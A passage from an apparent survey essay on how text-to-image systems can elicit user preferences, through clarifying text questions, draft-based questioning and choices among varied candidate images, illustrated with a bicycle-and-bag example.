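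A user may also have no preference. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could usually find an answer, but someone who types "a bicycle against a wall with a bag on it" may never have thought about which side the bag is on. If the system requires an answer, it adds a clause the user doesn't care about, and extra clauses can make it harder for the generator to satisfy the important ones. A "no preference" option would let the system leave that clause out.

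Questions about unimportant details are harder to prevent. M R and colleagues used a reward that counted every hidden detail equally. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, but a language model assigned those weights, so the results don't show that the questions covered what real users cared about most.

Looking at a first draft could help a system choose what to ask about. *ProactGen* (2026), which applies clarifying questions to video, has a model watch an initial attempt and then ask up to five questions about what is missing or uncertain. The model is instructed to ask the user instead of assuming the draft is correct. In the bicycle example, the draft might show a brown bag on the handlebars, and the system could ask about the bag's color and position.

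### Showing several images

A system can also ask by showing several images and letting the user choose. This suits people who recognise what they want but can't easily describe it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) simulates such users to test its visual questions. *Show, Don't Ask* (2026), a study of image search, gives the example of a request to make an outfit "more formal". This could mean a blazer, knitwear or darker colours, and it is easier to pick from pictures than to explain the difference.

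The images have to differ in useful ways. When a generator has a strong default, four images from the same prompt may all show a brown bag. Near-duplicates were also the most common failure in *Show, Don't Ask*, even though its method encourages variety. Writing a different prompt for each image is more reliable. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that lets the user set how often each value of an attribute should appear, then varies the prompts to match and checks the resulting images. It works with any generator, but the user has to know which attributes to vary. *T-DIG* (2026) assumes that people want different kinds of variation even from the same prompt, and trains a model to respond to their requests.

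A choice among four images can provide at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. In the bicycle example, colour and side together have about 2.47 bits of uncertainty if they are independent, so one choice can't always settle both. A choice can also mislead. If the only green bag is on the far side of the bicycle, a user who picks that image for its colour may seem to want the bag on the far side. Varying one attribute at a time avoids this confusion but takes more rounds.

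Showing the user images is also a slow way to discover that a prompt is missing something. M R and colleagues cite APPO, a method that improves a prompt by learning which images the user prefers. Its developers report that it struggles to recover missing key elements, such as the main object, because there are too many possibilities to search. A system that asks questions in text can ask the user directly what the object is.

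A text question is probably best for the bicycle's colour, since "dark green" is easy to type. Pictures may work better for placement, because the user can point to a bag on the rear rack without describing it. The chosen picture could also be used as a reference image for the final version. In Cazzaniga's clock experiment, a drawing conveyed the position of the hands far better than words did.
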